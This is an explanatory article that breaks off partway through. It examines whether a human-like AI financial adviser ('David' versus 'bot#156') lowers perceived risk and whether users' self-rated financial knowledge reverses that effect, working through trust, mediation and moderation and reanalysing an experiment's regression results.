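# Does a human-like AI assistant make its advice seem less risky, and does expertise reverse the effect?

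## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things that are not human. Companies often encourage it by giving their AI assistants a name, a face, a voice or a friendly manner. Many of these assistants now give advice on money, health and other matters where a mistake can do serious harm. Researchers have therefore asked whether a human-like presentation makes the advice seem less risky to follow, and whether people who know the subject react differently from people who do not.

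Suppose two investors ask an AI adviser what to do with their savings and receive the same recommendation, with the same reasons. One investor's adviser is called "bot#156", has a picture of a computer and uses a procedural tone. The other's is called "David", has a photograph of a man and opens with small talk. Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave a simulated financial adviser these two names in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. The chance of losing money is the same in both cases, so if investors advised by David tend to see less danger, the presentation has changed their judgement.

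*Anthropomorphic framing* is any presentation of an AI system as human-like, through its design, its manner of speaking or the way other people describe it. It covers all the differences between David and bot#156. The definition includes description because a company can call its product a "colleague" without changing the interface. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested description on its own by randomly assigning 954 people to see either human-like or plain accounts of fictitious AI products. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust the products.

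An *anthropomorphic cue* is a single feature of an assistant that a designer can vary, such as its name, photo, voice, small talk or use of the word "I". *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a taxonomy that sorts cues into identity cues (a name, a gender), verbal cues (small talk, politeness) and nonverbal cues (typing indicators, a delay before the reply). The effect of one cue can depend on which others are present. In experiments, nonverbal cues made an agent seem less human-like on their own, but more human-like when combined with a name or a human style of speech.

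*Perceived anthropomorphism* is how human-like a user says the system seems. Two people can look at the same photo of David and answer 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale, perhaps because one of them anthropomorphises everything or has used more chatbots. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, also distinguish observable cues from the human properties that people ascribe to the system. They found that researchers vary a good deal in how they measure the phenomenon. An experimenter can randomly assign cues but not impressions. If the people who find David most human-like also see the least risk, the photo may have caused both, or people who readily see a person in software may also be easy-going about money.

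### Risk, trust and reliance

*Risk perception* means a user's judgement of how risky it is to act on the assistant's advice. Perceived risk can be higher or lower than the actual risk, and lowering it is harmful only when it falls below the actual risk. Suppose the recommended fund has a one-in-five chance of losing money over the year. An investor who thought the chance was two in five, and who lowers her estimate to one in four after chatting with David, has a more accurate view and may accept sound advice that she would have refused. An investor whose estimate drops from one in five to one in twenty now underestimates the risk.

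Rating scales cannot distinguish between these two investors. Reani and colleagues asked for a single rating from 1 to 7, which is a reasonable way to detect a shift in perceived risk. But no rating on such a scale is the correct one, so the ratings cannot show whether a shift made people's perceptions less accurate.

Trust is the usual explanation for such a shift. In research on relations between people, trust often means a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions one may be unable to monitor or control. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea, and the division of trust into cognitive and affective dimensions, from trust between people to trust in machines. *Cognitive trust* is confidence in the assistant's competence and reliability, while *affective trust* is based on its apparent warmth and goodwill. An investor who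 thinks David's figures are probably right has cognitive trust, and one who feels that David has her interests at heart has affective trust.

*Trust calibration* is the match between how far users trust a system and how reliable it is. If an adviser is right three times in four, a user who expects it to be right that often has well-calibrated trust, but she may still follow its advice when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) base their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, on this distinction. People sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because they are short of time or have no alternative.

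*Overreliance* means following an assistant's advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a behavior rather than a feeling. The table shows overreliance alongside the other three possible outcomes. Its labels come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which took them from earlier work on AI-assisted decisions.

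| | The user follows the advice | The user ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (underreliance) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) | Corrective overriding |

Underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. Some studies measure both errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering game missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get help from an AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right.

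A count of how often people follow advice combines the two cells in the left-hand column. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with a system that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. When the interface showed that the two assessments agreed, people followed the system more, although it was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. They followed right and wrong advice alike. Giving an assistant a name and a photo could plausibly have the same effect, since neither shows whether a particular recommendation is sound.

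Investment advice is hard to place in the table because both sensible and foolish recommendations can make or lose money, so nobody knows for certain on the day of the decision which row applies. To measure overreliance, researchers need tasks with known answers, so much of the evidence on perceived risk and much of the evidence on wrong advice come from different experiments.

### Moderation and indirect effects

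*Moderation*, which statisticians also call an interaction, is a difference in the size or direction of an effect between groups of users. Suppose people who know little about finance rate the risk of the recommendation at 4.0 out of 7 in the bot#156 version and 3.4 in the David version, while knowledgeable people rate it at 4.5 and 4.3. The human-like presentation would lower perceived risk by 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Knowledge moderates the effect because the drop is smaller among knowledgeable people. They also see more risk in both versions, but that difference could exist without any moderation.

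An *indirect effect* is the part of a statistical association that runs through a third variable, in this case trust. Suppose each extra point of perceived anthropomorphism goes with 0.5 points more cognitive trust, and each extra point of cognitive trust goes with 0.4 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect effect:

0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20

The direct effect is the association between perceived anthropomorphism and perceived risk that remains after the analysis accounts for trust. If the indirect effect is −0.20 and the direct effect is −0.05, the total effect is −0.25. The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the direct effect were +0.20 instead, the total would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that perceived anthropomorphism and perceived risk are unrelated.

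These quantities are called "effects", but they may not be causal. An experimenter can randomly choose which investors get the David version, but investors already differ in how readily they trust. An optimist may trust David more and also worry less about losing money, so high trust and low perceived risk would go together without one causing the other. The usual calculation assumes that there is no such hidden common cause. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that this assumption usually fails because experiments randomize the treatment but not the intermediate variable.

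### Three meanings of "reverse"

A claim that expertise reverses the effect can rest on any of three different findings. The next table compares the people from the last example, who know little about finance, with three imaginary groups of knowledgeable users. The numbers are invented, and each is the change in perceived risk associated with a one-point increase in perceived anthropomorphism.

| Group | Indirect effect through trust | Direct effect | Total effect |
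|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Knowledgeable users: attenuation | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Knowledgeable users: reversal of one route | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Knowledgeable users: reversal of the total effect | −0.12 | +0.20 | +0.08 |

*Attenuation* means that the effect is weaker in one group but has the same direction, while *reversal* means that it has opposite directions in the two groups. The knowledgeable users in the second row still see less risk in a more human-like adviser. In the third row, one route reverses for them. The direct effect is positive, but the negative indirect effect outweighs it, so the total effect is still slightly negative. The total effect reverses only in the last row, where knowledgeable users see more risk in a more human-like adviser. A bank that mistook attenuation for reversal would assume that a friendly manner makes its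 experienced customers more wary, when it actually reassures them, though less than it reassures other customers.

The total effect can also change direction between groups when neither the direct nor the indirect effect does. If the laypeople's direct effect were +0.05 instead of −0.05, their total would be −0.15. They would then have a negative indirect effect and a positive direct effect, like the group in the last row. But their total would be negative while that group's is positive, because only in that group is the direct effect larger than the indirect one.

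Medicine has a similar distinction. The drug tamoxifen helps patients with two types of early breast cancer but helps those with one type more, and *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* classes this as a quantitative interaction. The article calls an interaction qualitative when a treatment helps one group and is "ineffective or harmful" in another. This definition is broader than reversal, because a treatment that has no effect in one group has not changed direction.

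Attenuation is also hard to establish, partly because it can depend on the scale. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) illustrate this with simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to reduce quitting. Mentoring cut the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The on-site staff benefited more in percentage points, but the remote staff benefited more in relative terms. Risk ratings have a similar problem. If one group already rates the risk near 1 out of 7, small talk can't lower the rating much further, so the effect will look attenuated regardless of what the users feel.

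The other difficulty is that a study needs surprisingly many participants to detect an effect that shrinks in one group without changing direction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and estimated that the median study had about an 18% chance (a power of 0.18) of detecting an interaction of typical size if it existed. A study that finds no difference between experts and laypeople is therefore weak evidence that they respond alike.

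### Expertise and kinds of evidence

*Self-rated knowledge* is how much users say they know about a subject. *Measured expertise* is knowledge shown by a profession, a qualification or a test. Reani and colleagues used self-ratings of knowledge about financial markets and investing. They argue that felt competence guides a user's judgement, but accept that such ratings may partly reflect self-confidence or familiarity. For example, an amateur trader might rate himself 6 out of 7 after one lucky year, while a cautious accountant might rate herself 4. If people with high ratings react differently to David, the reason could be their confidence rather than their knowledge.

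Studies of people with proven expertise are rarer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review recruited lay users or crowd workers, and that studies of reliance mostly measure expertise through self-reports. So an accountant and an overconfident amateur could easily end up in the same "high knowledge" group.

Randomised experiments can measure the average effect of a human-like cue on perceived risk. Surveys can show only whether people who see an assistant as human-like also tend to trust it more or less. Tests with wrong advice can show whether the assistant's presentation changes how people act on that advice. Comparing experts with laypeople can show whether the two groups respond differently, but not whether expertise causes the difference.

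## Why a human-like manner might lower or raise perceived risk

Some psychological theories imply that David should make an investment look safer than bot#156 does, and others imply that he should make it look riskier. Almost all of them come from research outside financial advice, on politeness towards computers, the faces of robots and the way people weigh arguments. Deriving a prediction about risk from them therefore takes extra steps, which are usually the doubtful part of the reasoning.

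### Treating a computer as a person

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his colleagues ran experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed these experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people do this "mindlessly", without considering whether the rules fit a machine. This is the *social-response account*, which researchers usually call "Computers Are Social Actors".

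The best-known experiment was about politeness to computers. A computer taught people 20 facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. In the original 1994 study, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were sparing the computer's feelings.

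A human-like cue would affect perceived risk by triggering a social rule. The user would judge the assistant as she would judge a person with the same manner, and that judgement would affect how risky the advice seems. The effect could go in either direction, depending on her experience of such people. A user who finds friendly human advisers reassuring should find a friendly assistant reassuring too, but a user who once bought a bad pension from a charming man should not. The effect of a cue can also depend on the topic. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes an experiment in which a computer with a female voice seemed to know more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice more about technical subjects. By the same stereotype, a female voice might make advice on relationships seem less risky and advice on tax seem more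 risky.

Nass and his colleagues expected no difference between novices and experts. In a 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass reported that even people who knew a lot about computers applied social rules to them. In a later book, Byron Reeves and Nass called such responses "true for every group we have tested". But knowing about computers is different from knowing about finance, so extending the claim to financial experts is a guess.

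The claim that everyone responds this way is also in doubt. The original politeness experiment had twenty participants, too few to support a theory about everyone. When Heyselaar (2023) repeated it with 132 people for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. Alternatively, participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both.

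The failed replication is weaker evidence about David, because the desktop computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", whereas David has a photograph and makes small talk. Petrasch and Jucks (2026) expect the account to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues. In their own experiment, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, 327 students, about two thirds of whom had extensive experience with chatbots, judged scenes such as one in which a chatbot sends a student to a cafeteria that turns out to be closed and the student replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants tended to expect the chatbot to notice the sarcasm, although it had no way of knowing that the cafeteria was closed. They may have been treating the chatbot as a person, but they may also have forgotten that it did not know what they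 knew.

Experience could still matter in the longer run. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the account in which people who spend a lot of time with such systems gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them. The original experiments could not have detected this because, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, they typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules. If the revision is right, the relevant experience is with chatbots, so an accountant who has never used one might respond to David more socially than a student who knows nothing about money but talks to a chatbot every day.

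### Why some users see a person in the software

The social-response account is about what people do when they meet a human-like cue. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo asked why some people see human qualities in a thing more readily than others do. Their three-factor theory, in *On seeing human* (2007), names three causes:

- **Knowledge about people.** The user's knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply to the thing in front of her.
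- **The wish to understand.** She wants to explain what the thing does and deal with it effectively.
- **The wish for company.** She lacks social contact and looks for it elsewhere.

Knowledge about people matters because most of us know far more about humans than about anything else, so we tend to draw on it when we guess what an unfamiliar thing is like. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) explain the theory this way in *All Too Human?*. They also cite an experiment on the wish for company, in which people whom the researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like.

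The theory explains perceived anthropomorphism but not perceived risk. Uncertainty may connect the two. Akbulut and colleagues describe anthropomorphism as a way to ease the discomfort of the unknown by interpreting something unpredictable in familiar terms. If advice feels risky partly because the adviser is strange, seeing the adviser as a person could make the advice feel safer. That last step is an addition to the theory, and it could fail, because a user may understand David as a man who wants her money and still find his advice risky.

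The theory's prediction for experts depends on the kind of expertise they have. An engineer who builds language models can explain David's replies without imagining a person behind them. A fund manager may not know how language models work, but she can understand the recommendation itself, so she may feel less need to understand the adviser. Both should see David as less human-like than a novice does, which would weaken any effect on perceived risk but not reverse it.

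*Who Sees Human?* presents a measure of people's lasting tendency to anthropomorphise and finds that this tendency predicts how much they trust an agent. The tendency may therefore be a hidden cause of both high human-likeness ratings and high trust.

Nass and his colleagues distinguished the automatic social responses they described from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief. If they were right, a photo could change how risky the advice feels even to a user who sincerely says that David is only a program. Lombard and Xu treat the two as complementary, with the automatic response being mindless and the belief mindful. A study that measures human-likeness with a questionnaire would therefore pick up mainly the mindful one.

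### From seeming able or likeable to seeming safe

The most direct argument for lower perceived risk is that a fluent, human-like manner makes the assistant seem capable, so the user gains cognitive trust and sees the advice as less likely to be wrong. Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants with human-like fluency seemed more intelligent and competent, and people were more willing to hand tasks to assistants that seemed this way.

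Fluency is only one part of a human-like manner. Petrasch and Jucks cite evidence that people rely more on a language model's advice when they attribute intelligence to it, and can rely less on it when they attribute emotions to it. A clear explanation in the first person may therefore raise David's perceived competence more than a remark about the weather does, even if both make David seem human.

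Competence may also not be enough to earn trust. Li and colleagues describe a well-known model of social judgement in which people assess others on competence and warmth (good intentions). They argue that users may distrust an AI system that is competent but not warm, such as a self-driving car that handles traffic well but that passengers fear might put speed ahead of safety. A financial adviser raises the same worry, because a competent adviser with bad intentions is more dangerous than an incompetent one.

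Some researchers add an intermediate step, *social presence*, which is the sense that someone else is there and responding. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* places social presence between human-like cues and trust in an AI health adviser that users know is artificial. Users still encounter the adviser's face or voice, but knowing it is artificial may change how they interpret these cues.

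The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues used the name *affect heuristic* for the tendency to judge a risk by how one feels about the thing in question. People who like a thing tend to see less danger in it. The heuristic requires no judgement of competence. In David's case, the small talk would produce a pleasant feeling, and the user would rely on that feeling to judge how risky the fund is. Li and colleagues give a similar role to emotional trust, the sense of security and comfort that users have when they rely on an AI system, which can reduce their perception of risk.

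According to the competence argument, designing David to be friendlier should not change perceived risk once users have judged how able he is. The affect heuristic predicts that friendliness should lower perceived risk by making users like him more, even if he seems no more able than before. Reani and colleagues measured cognitive and affective trust separately, and only cognitive trust was associated with lower perceived risk. The affect heuristic also predicts that a user who finds David irritating or creepy should see more risk in the fund.

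Both arguments apply to experts and novices alike. An expert who thinks David more able, or likes him more, should see less risk for the same reasons a novice would. Predicting a difference between them requires an extra assumption, for instance that experts infer less about ability from small talk.

### How a human-like manner could backfire

The *uncanny valley* is the drop in people's liking for a machine when it looks almost human. Masahiro Mori proposed the idea for robots and suggested that the eerie feeling might come from an instinct that protects us from danger. Lombard and Xu note that the effect fits the social-response account, because a machine would hardly disturb people if they did not respond to it socially.

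Reani and colleagues apply the uncanny valley to a financial chatbot by extending it from looks to language. They argue that users feel uneasy when language is human-like but not fully coherent, and that they take the unease as a sign of risk. This is less convincing for current systems than for older ones. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people can no longer reliably tell AI-written text from human text, so David's sentences may be too good to cause this unease. A mismatch, such as a photograph of a real man beside a reply that arrives in half a second, seems a more likely cause.

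Under the uncanny valley hypothesis, perceived risk should fall as an assistant becomes somewhat human-like, rise when it is nearly human and feels eerie, and fall again if it becomes indistinguishable from a person. An experiment with only two versions could therefore find an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on how human-like each version is. Knowledge of finance should not affect how eerie the assistant feels, though an expert might notice an incoherent answer sooner.

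The objection that David is unprofessional is separate from the one about eeriness. People expect a financial adviser to be analytical, so jokes and small talk may make him seem less competent, which would lower cognitive trust and raise perceived risk. Reani and colleagues make this argument themselves, but it is in tension with their hypothesis that anthropomorphism would increase cognitive trust. Both can be true if some human-like features suggest competence and others undermine it, but then the overall effect depends on which features a designer combines. It should also depend on the subject, since patients may expect a nurse to have a warm manner that seems out of place in a stockbroker.

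Warmth can also look like *salesmanship*. A user who has no doubt about David's ability may still wonder why he is being so nice, conclude that he wants to sell something, and trust his intentions less. Reani and colleagues mention this possibility. If it is right, friendliness should do the most harm when the adviser has something to gain, such as when a bank's chatbot recommends the bank's own fund, and little harm when the chatbot recommends paying off a credit card from another company.

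A human-like manner could also raise perceived risk without provoking dislike. Li and colleagues describe the *machine heuristic*, the tendency to see automated systems as safer and more trustworthy than people. A user who thinks this way may assume that bot#156 has no moods, favourites or commission, but be less likely to assume this of David the more he resembles a person. On this account, perceived risk should rise only to about the level it would have with a human adviser. People differ in how strongly they hold the belief, and a human-like manner should not raise perceived risk in this way for those who never thought machines objective. If experts are more sceptical of machines than novices are, David should raise perceived risk less among experts.

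### What expertise should change

Researchers usually turn to the *heuristic-systematic model* to explain differences between experts and laypeople, which none of the theories above was designed to do. The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed the model to explain persuasion. It distinguishes systematic processing, in which people examine the content of a message, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or has an impressive title. Systematic processing takes effort and ability, so people who cannot judge the content, or do not care to, rely more on the cues.

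A financial expert can ask whether the fund's fees are high and whether its holdings are too concentrated. A novice often can't, and has little to go on except David. Suppose each user's perceived risk is a weighted average of two impressions:

perceived risk = *w* × (risk suggested by the adviser's manner) + (1 − *w*) × (risk suggested by the recommendation)

The weight *w* measures how much the user relies on manner, from 0 to 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose bot#156's manner suggests a risk of 5 out of 7, David's suggests 3, and the recommendation itself suggests 4 in both versions.

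| User | Weight on manner (*w*) | Perceived risk with bot#156 | Perceived risk with David | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | −1.2 |
| Expert | 0.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| Expert who ignores manner | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The difference is always −2 × *w*, so it shrinks as *w* falls and disappears at zero, but no permissible value of *w* makes it positive. Relying less on cues can therefore weaken the effect but not reverse it. The same is true if David's manner makes the fund look riskier to everyone.

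Explaining a reversal requires a further premise, which may be that David's manner means something different to experts. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts penalise warmth more, perhaps because they associate it with selling or a lack of rigour. This is an interpretation, since the researchers did not measure what participants inferred from a friendly tone. It also fits poorly with the idea that experts pay little attention to manner, because a large reversal requires them to give manner substantial weight. If the expert in the example gives it a weight of 0.1, then even if David's manner suggested the maximum risk of 7 and the bot's suggested the minimum of 1, her perceived risk would be only 0.6 points higher with David.

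Experts might discount a conversational style if they treat tone as evidence. Someone who has watched colleagues use charm to sell poor products could reasonably count charm against a recommendation. Reani and colleagues allow for something like this by classifying the name and photo under heuristic processing but conversational style under systematic processing. On that classification, the heuristic-systematic model predicts only that experts will discount the assistant's name, "David", and his photo, and gives no reason to expect them to discount small talk.

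The effect could also reverse even if experts penalise warmth no more than novices do. Suppose David's apparent competence lowers novices' perceived risk by 0.20 and suspicion of salesmanship raises it by 0.10, for a total of −0.10. If experts are just as suspicious but his manner lowers their perceived risk by only 0.05, their total is +0.05. This assumes that expertise weakens the reassurance more than the suspicion. If it halved both, the total would be −0.05, and David's manner would still lower perceived risk.

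Characteristics other than knowledge could also reverse the effect, as Kim and McGill found with people's sense of power. Experts may pay little attention to the content of advice if they are tired or uninterested, and investment advice is often too uncertain for expert scrutiny to establish whether it is sound. The model would gain support if experts reacted more than novices to a change in the quality of the advice, and less to a change in David's name.

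The table gives each theory's prediction for an assistant that becomes more human-like while its advice stays the same.

| Theory | Perceived risk among novices | Perceived risk among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Social-response account | Falls or rises, as it would with a person of the same manner | Same as novices |
| Three-factor theory, if familiarity reassures | Falls, most among users who are lonely or eager to understand the system | Falls less, if expertise makes the system seem less human-like |
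| Competence and trust | Falls if the manner suggests ability | Falls; no difference without an extra assumption |
| Affect heuristic | Falls if users like the manner, rises if they dislike it | Same direction as novices with the same feelings |
| Uncanny valley | Rises when the assistant seems almost human | Same as novices |
| Warmth as unprofessional or as salesmanship | Rises | Rises, perhaps more |
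| Loss of the belief that machines are objective | Rises to about the level of a human adviser | Rises less, if experts hold the belief less strongly |
| Heuristic-systematic model, if the manner reassures | Falls | Falls less, or does not change (attenuation) |
| The same model, plus a penalty for warmth that outweighs the reassurance only among experts | Falls | Rises (reversal) |

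## The financial-adviser experiment that tested both parts of the question

Reani and colleagues ran the experiment with David and bot#156 to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. Some experiments had found that people trust human-like systems more, and others that people see more risk in them, although trust and perceived risk usually move in opposite directions. They suspected that the effect depends on how much the user knows. Their experiment, released in February 2026, tested whether a human-like adviser makes an investment seem less risky and whether the user's knowledge changes this.

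The researchers assigned the adviser's design at random. But almost everything they report about risk comes from correlations among participants' answers, so random assignment supports much less of their argument than a reader might expect.

### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 1,430 people through the online platform Prolific and kept the 1,256 who passed attention checks. More than 90% were from the United States, their average age was 38, and about two thirds had a university degree. Each participant asked a simulated adviser how to invest some savings. A window beside the chat showed suggestions for what to ask, which kept the conversations similar. The adviser then recommended an investment and gave reasons. Participants rated the recommendation but did not have to invest anything.

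The adviser's avatar, name and manner of speaking could each be either David's or bot#156's, which gave eight designs. The manner of speaking included non-verbal signals such as the dots that appear while the adviser "thinks". An equal split would put 157 people in each design.

After the chat, participants completed five measures, all on scales from 1 to 7. The standard deviation in the last column shows how much the answers varied around the mean.

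| Measure | Number of questions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived anthropomorphism | 4 | 3.85 | 1.64 |
| Cognitive trust | 5 | 4.16 | 0.88 |
| Affective trust | 5 | 4.09 | 1.15 |
| Perceived risk | 1 | 3.57 | 1.59 |
| Self-rated financial knowledge | 1 | 3.96 | 1.67 |

The questions about human-likeness come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which researchers developed for robots. People rate the system on a scale between two opposite words, such as "fake" and "natural" (an example from *Humans vs. Robots*, which also used the questionnaire). Phillips and de Visser (2026) point out in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* that this part of the questionnaire mixes questions about how human a system looks with questions about the human qualities people ascribe to it. A high score for David could therefore mean that his photo looks real or that he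 seems to have a mind.

Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020) had used the risk question in *What Drives Risk Perception*, where people looked at charts of possible returns and answered, "How risky do you perceive this investment product to be?" That wording refers to the product rather than the adviser, so an investor who thinks David is competent and honest could still answer 6 because he recommended shares and she knows that shares can fall. Reani and colleagues interpret the answer as the risk of following the adviser's recommendation, which would also include the chance that the adviser is wrong, but a single question cannot separate that chance from the risk of the product itself.

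For self-rated knowledge, the researchers cite *Informal financial education and consumer financial capability* (Chen, Lu and Wang, 2022), which asked people to rate their overall financial knowledge from 1 to 7. That study also tested people with six questions on topics such as compound interest, inflation and bond prices, but the chatbot experiment had no such test. *Perception Bias in the Financial Knowledge of American Adults*, which uses survey data from 26,218 people, treats the gap between self-rated and tested knowledge as a bias, whether people overrate or underrate what they know.

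The timing of the knowledge question also matters. Reani and colleagues mention questions about financial knowledge both before and after the chat. If the analysis used the later rating, a pleasant conversation with David could have made some participants feel better informed than they had before it.

### How human the eight designs seemed

The designs did change how human-like the adviser seemed, but not by much. The researchers report an eta squared (η²) of 0.016 for the eight designs. Eta squared is the share of the variation in a measure that lies between groups:

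η² = variation between the eight groups ÷ total variation = 0.016

The designs account for 1.6% of the variation in perceived anthropomorphism. The other 98.4% is variation among people who saw the same design. The effect of the designs is small but probably real, because differences this large between designs would be rare if they had no effect (p = 0.005).

The next table compares the two versions of each cue, averaging over the other two cues.

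| Cue | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| Avatar | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 | 0.934 |

The adviser's manner of speaking mattered most, the photo's effect was borderline, and the name made no difference. The full David version, with photo, name and small talk, scored 0.57 points higher than the full bot#156 version. A version with David's photo and name but without his friendly speech scored about 0.08 points lower than the full bot#156 version, a gap small enough to be chance.

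This pattern only partly matches earlier results, although the researchers describe it as in line with them. Bao, Chen and colleagues (2022) had tested the same three cues in *Convincing or Odd* and found that the name and the manner of speaking mattered, while the picture had less influence than they expected. Only the manner of speaking clearly worked in both experiments. For a company that wants its assistant to seem human, the results support working on how it talks but conflict on whether to give it a name.

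### The regression, term by term

To connect these impressions with perceived risk, Reani and colleagues used a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts each participant's risk rating from their other answers. Writing PA for perceived anthropomorphism, CT for cognitive trust, AT for affective trust and K for self-rated knowledge, the equation is:

risk = β₀ + β₁ age + β₂ gender + β₃ education + β₄ income + β₅ PA + β₆ CT + β₇ AT + β₈ K + β₉ (PA × K) + ε

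| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | The predicted rating if every other term were zero | 4.348 |
| β₁ to β₄ | Differences in risk ratings that go with age, gender, education and income | None significant |
| β₅ | The change in perceived risk per point of PA, for someone whose K is zero | −0.021 (not significant) |
| β₆ | The change per point of cognitive trust | −0.354 (p < 0.001) |
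| β₇ | The change per point of affective trust | 0.080 (not significant) |
| β₈ | The change per point of self-rated knowledge, for someone whose PA is zero | −0.010 (not significant) |
| β₉ | The amount by which the PA slope grows with each extra point of K | 0.032 (not significant) |
| ε | The part of a participant's rating that the equation fails to predict | Differs by participant |

The β₉ term lets the link between human-likeness and risk vary with knowledge. The slope of that link is β₅ + β₉K, where K is the participant's knowledge rating. For a participant who rates her knowledge at 5, the slope is −0.021 + 0.032 × 5 = 0.139. If she found the adviser one point more human-like and trusted it just as much, the equation would predict a risk rating about 0.14 points higher. The negative sign of β₅ is unimportant because β₅ is the slope at a knowledge rating of zero, and the scale starts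 at 1.

Apart from the constant β₀, only cognitive trust has a significant coefficient in this equation. Together, the terms account for 7.3% of the variation in risk ratings. The variation came mostly from things the researchers did not measure, such as how much each participant worries about money.

The researchers built the equation up in steps, and the early steps are more revealing than the final one. When they included only PA and the four background characteristics, each extra point of PA went with 0.084 points *more* perceived risk. When they added cognitive trust, the coefficient rose to 0.154. The difference between the two figures is the indirect effect. Each point of PA went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk:

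0.154 + 0.218 × (−0.320) = 0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084

Perceived human-likeness was linked to perceived risk in two opposing ways. People who found the adviser more human-like thought it more competent, and people who thought it competent saw less risk. But among people with the same level of cognitive trust, those who found the adviser more human-like saw more risk, and this direct association is about twice as large as the indirect one through competence. Across all participants, those who found the adviser more human-like tended to see slightly more risk, with a correlation of 0.10 between perceived anthropomorphism and perceived risk.

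### What changes with self-rated knowledge

The researchers calculated the two routes at knowledge ratings of 2.29 (low) and 5.63 (high), one standard deviation below and above the mean. Both points are on a line fitted to all the data, so the "high" column below does not describe a separate group of experts. The first two rows are the published results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The other three are calculated from the published figures and have no confidence intervals.

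| Change in perceived risk per point of PA | Low knowledge (2.29) | High knowledge (5.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect through cognitive trust | −0.093 [−0.128, −0.059] | −0.060 [−0.087, −0.037] |
| Direct effect | 0.042 [−0.057, 0.141] | 0.161 [0.070, 0.248] |
| Sum of these two | −0.051 | +0.101 |
| Indirect effect through affective trust | +0.034 | +0.027 |
| Sum of all three | −0.017 | +0.128 |

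In the published estimates, the cognitive-trust route is negative at both levels of knowledge and about a third weaker at the higher one. The direct effect is positive at both levels, although its interval includes zero at low knowledge. Only their sum changes sign, from about −0.05 at low knowledge to about +0.10 at high knowledge, because the direct effect grows while the offsetting reassurance from cognitive trust shrinks. If this is a reversal, only the total effect reverses, and experts can show it while still finding a human-like adviser more competent.

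The evidence for the negative half of that reversal is weak. The −0.05 estimate for low knowledge leaves out affective trust, which was associated with slightly more perceived risk. Including it brings the estimate to about −0.02, close to zero on a seven-point scale. The direct effect at low knowledge is also uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, which is much larger than either estimate. Human-likeness may therefore have almost no association with perceived risk among people who say they know little, and a small positive one among people who say they know a lot. The results fit this description at least as well as they fit a reversal.

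The evidence for a positive slope among participants with high self-rated knowledge is firmer, but the slope is small. At +0.10, a participant in this group who rated the adviser's human-likeness at 5 would rate the risk 0.3 points higher than one who rated it at 2.

On these figures, the link between human-likeness and perceived risk turns from negative to positive at a knowledge rating of about 3.4, or about 2.7 with affective trust included. The average rating was 3.96, so for a typical participant, more human-likeness goes with more perceived risk.

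How much would someone have to know for the trust route itself to reverse? In the published model, the link between perceived anthropomorphism and cognitive trust is:

link = 0.303 − 0.023 × K

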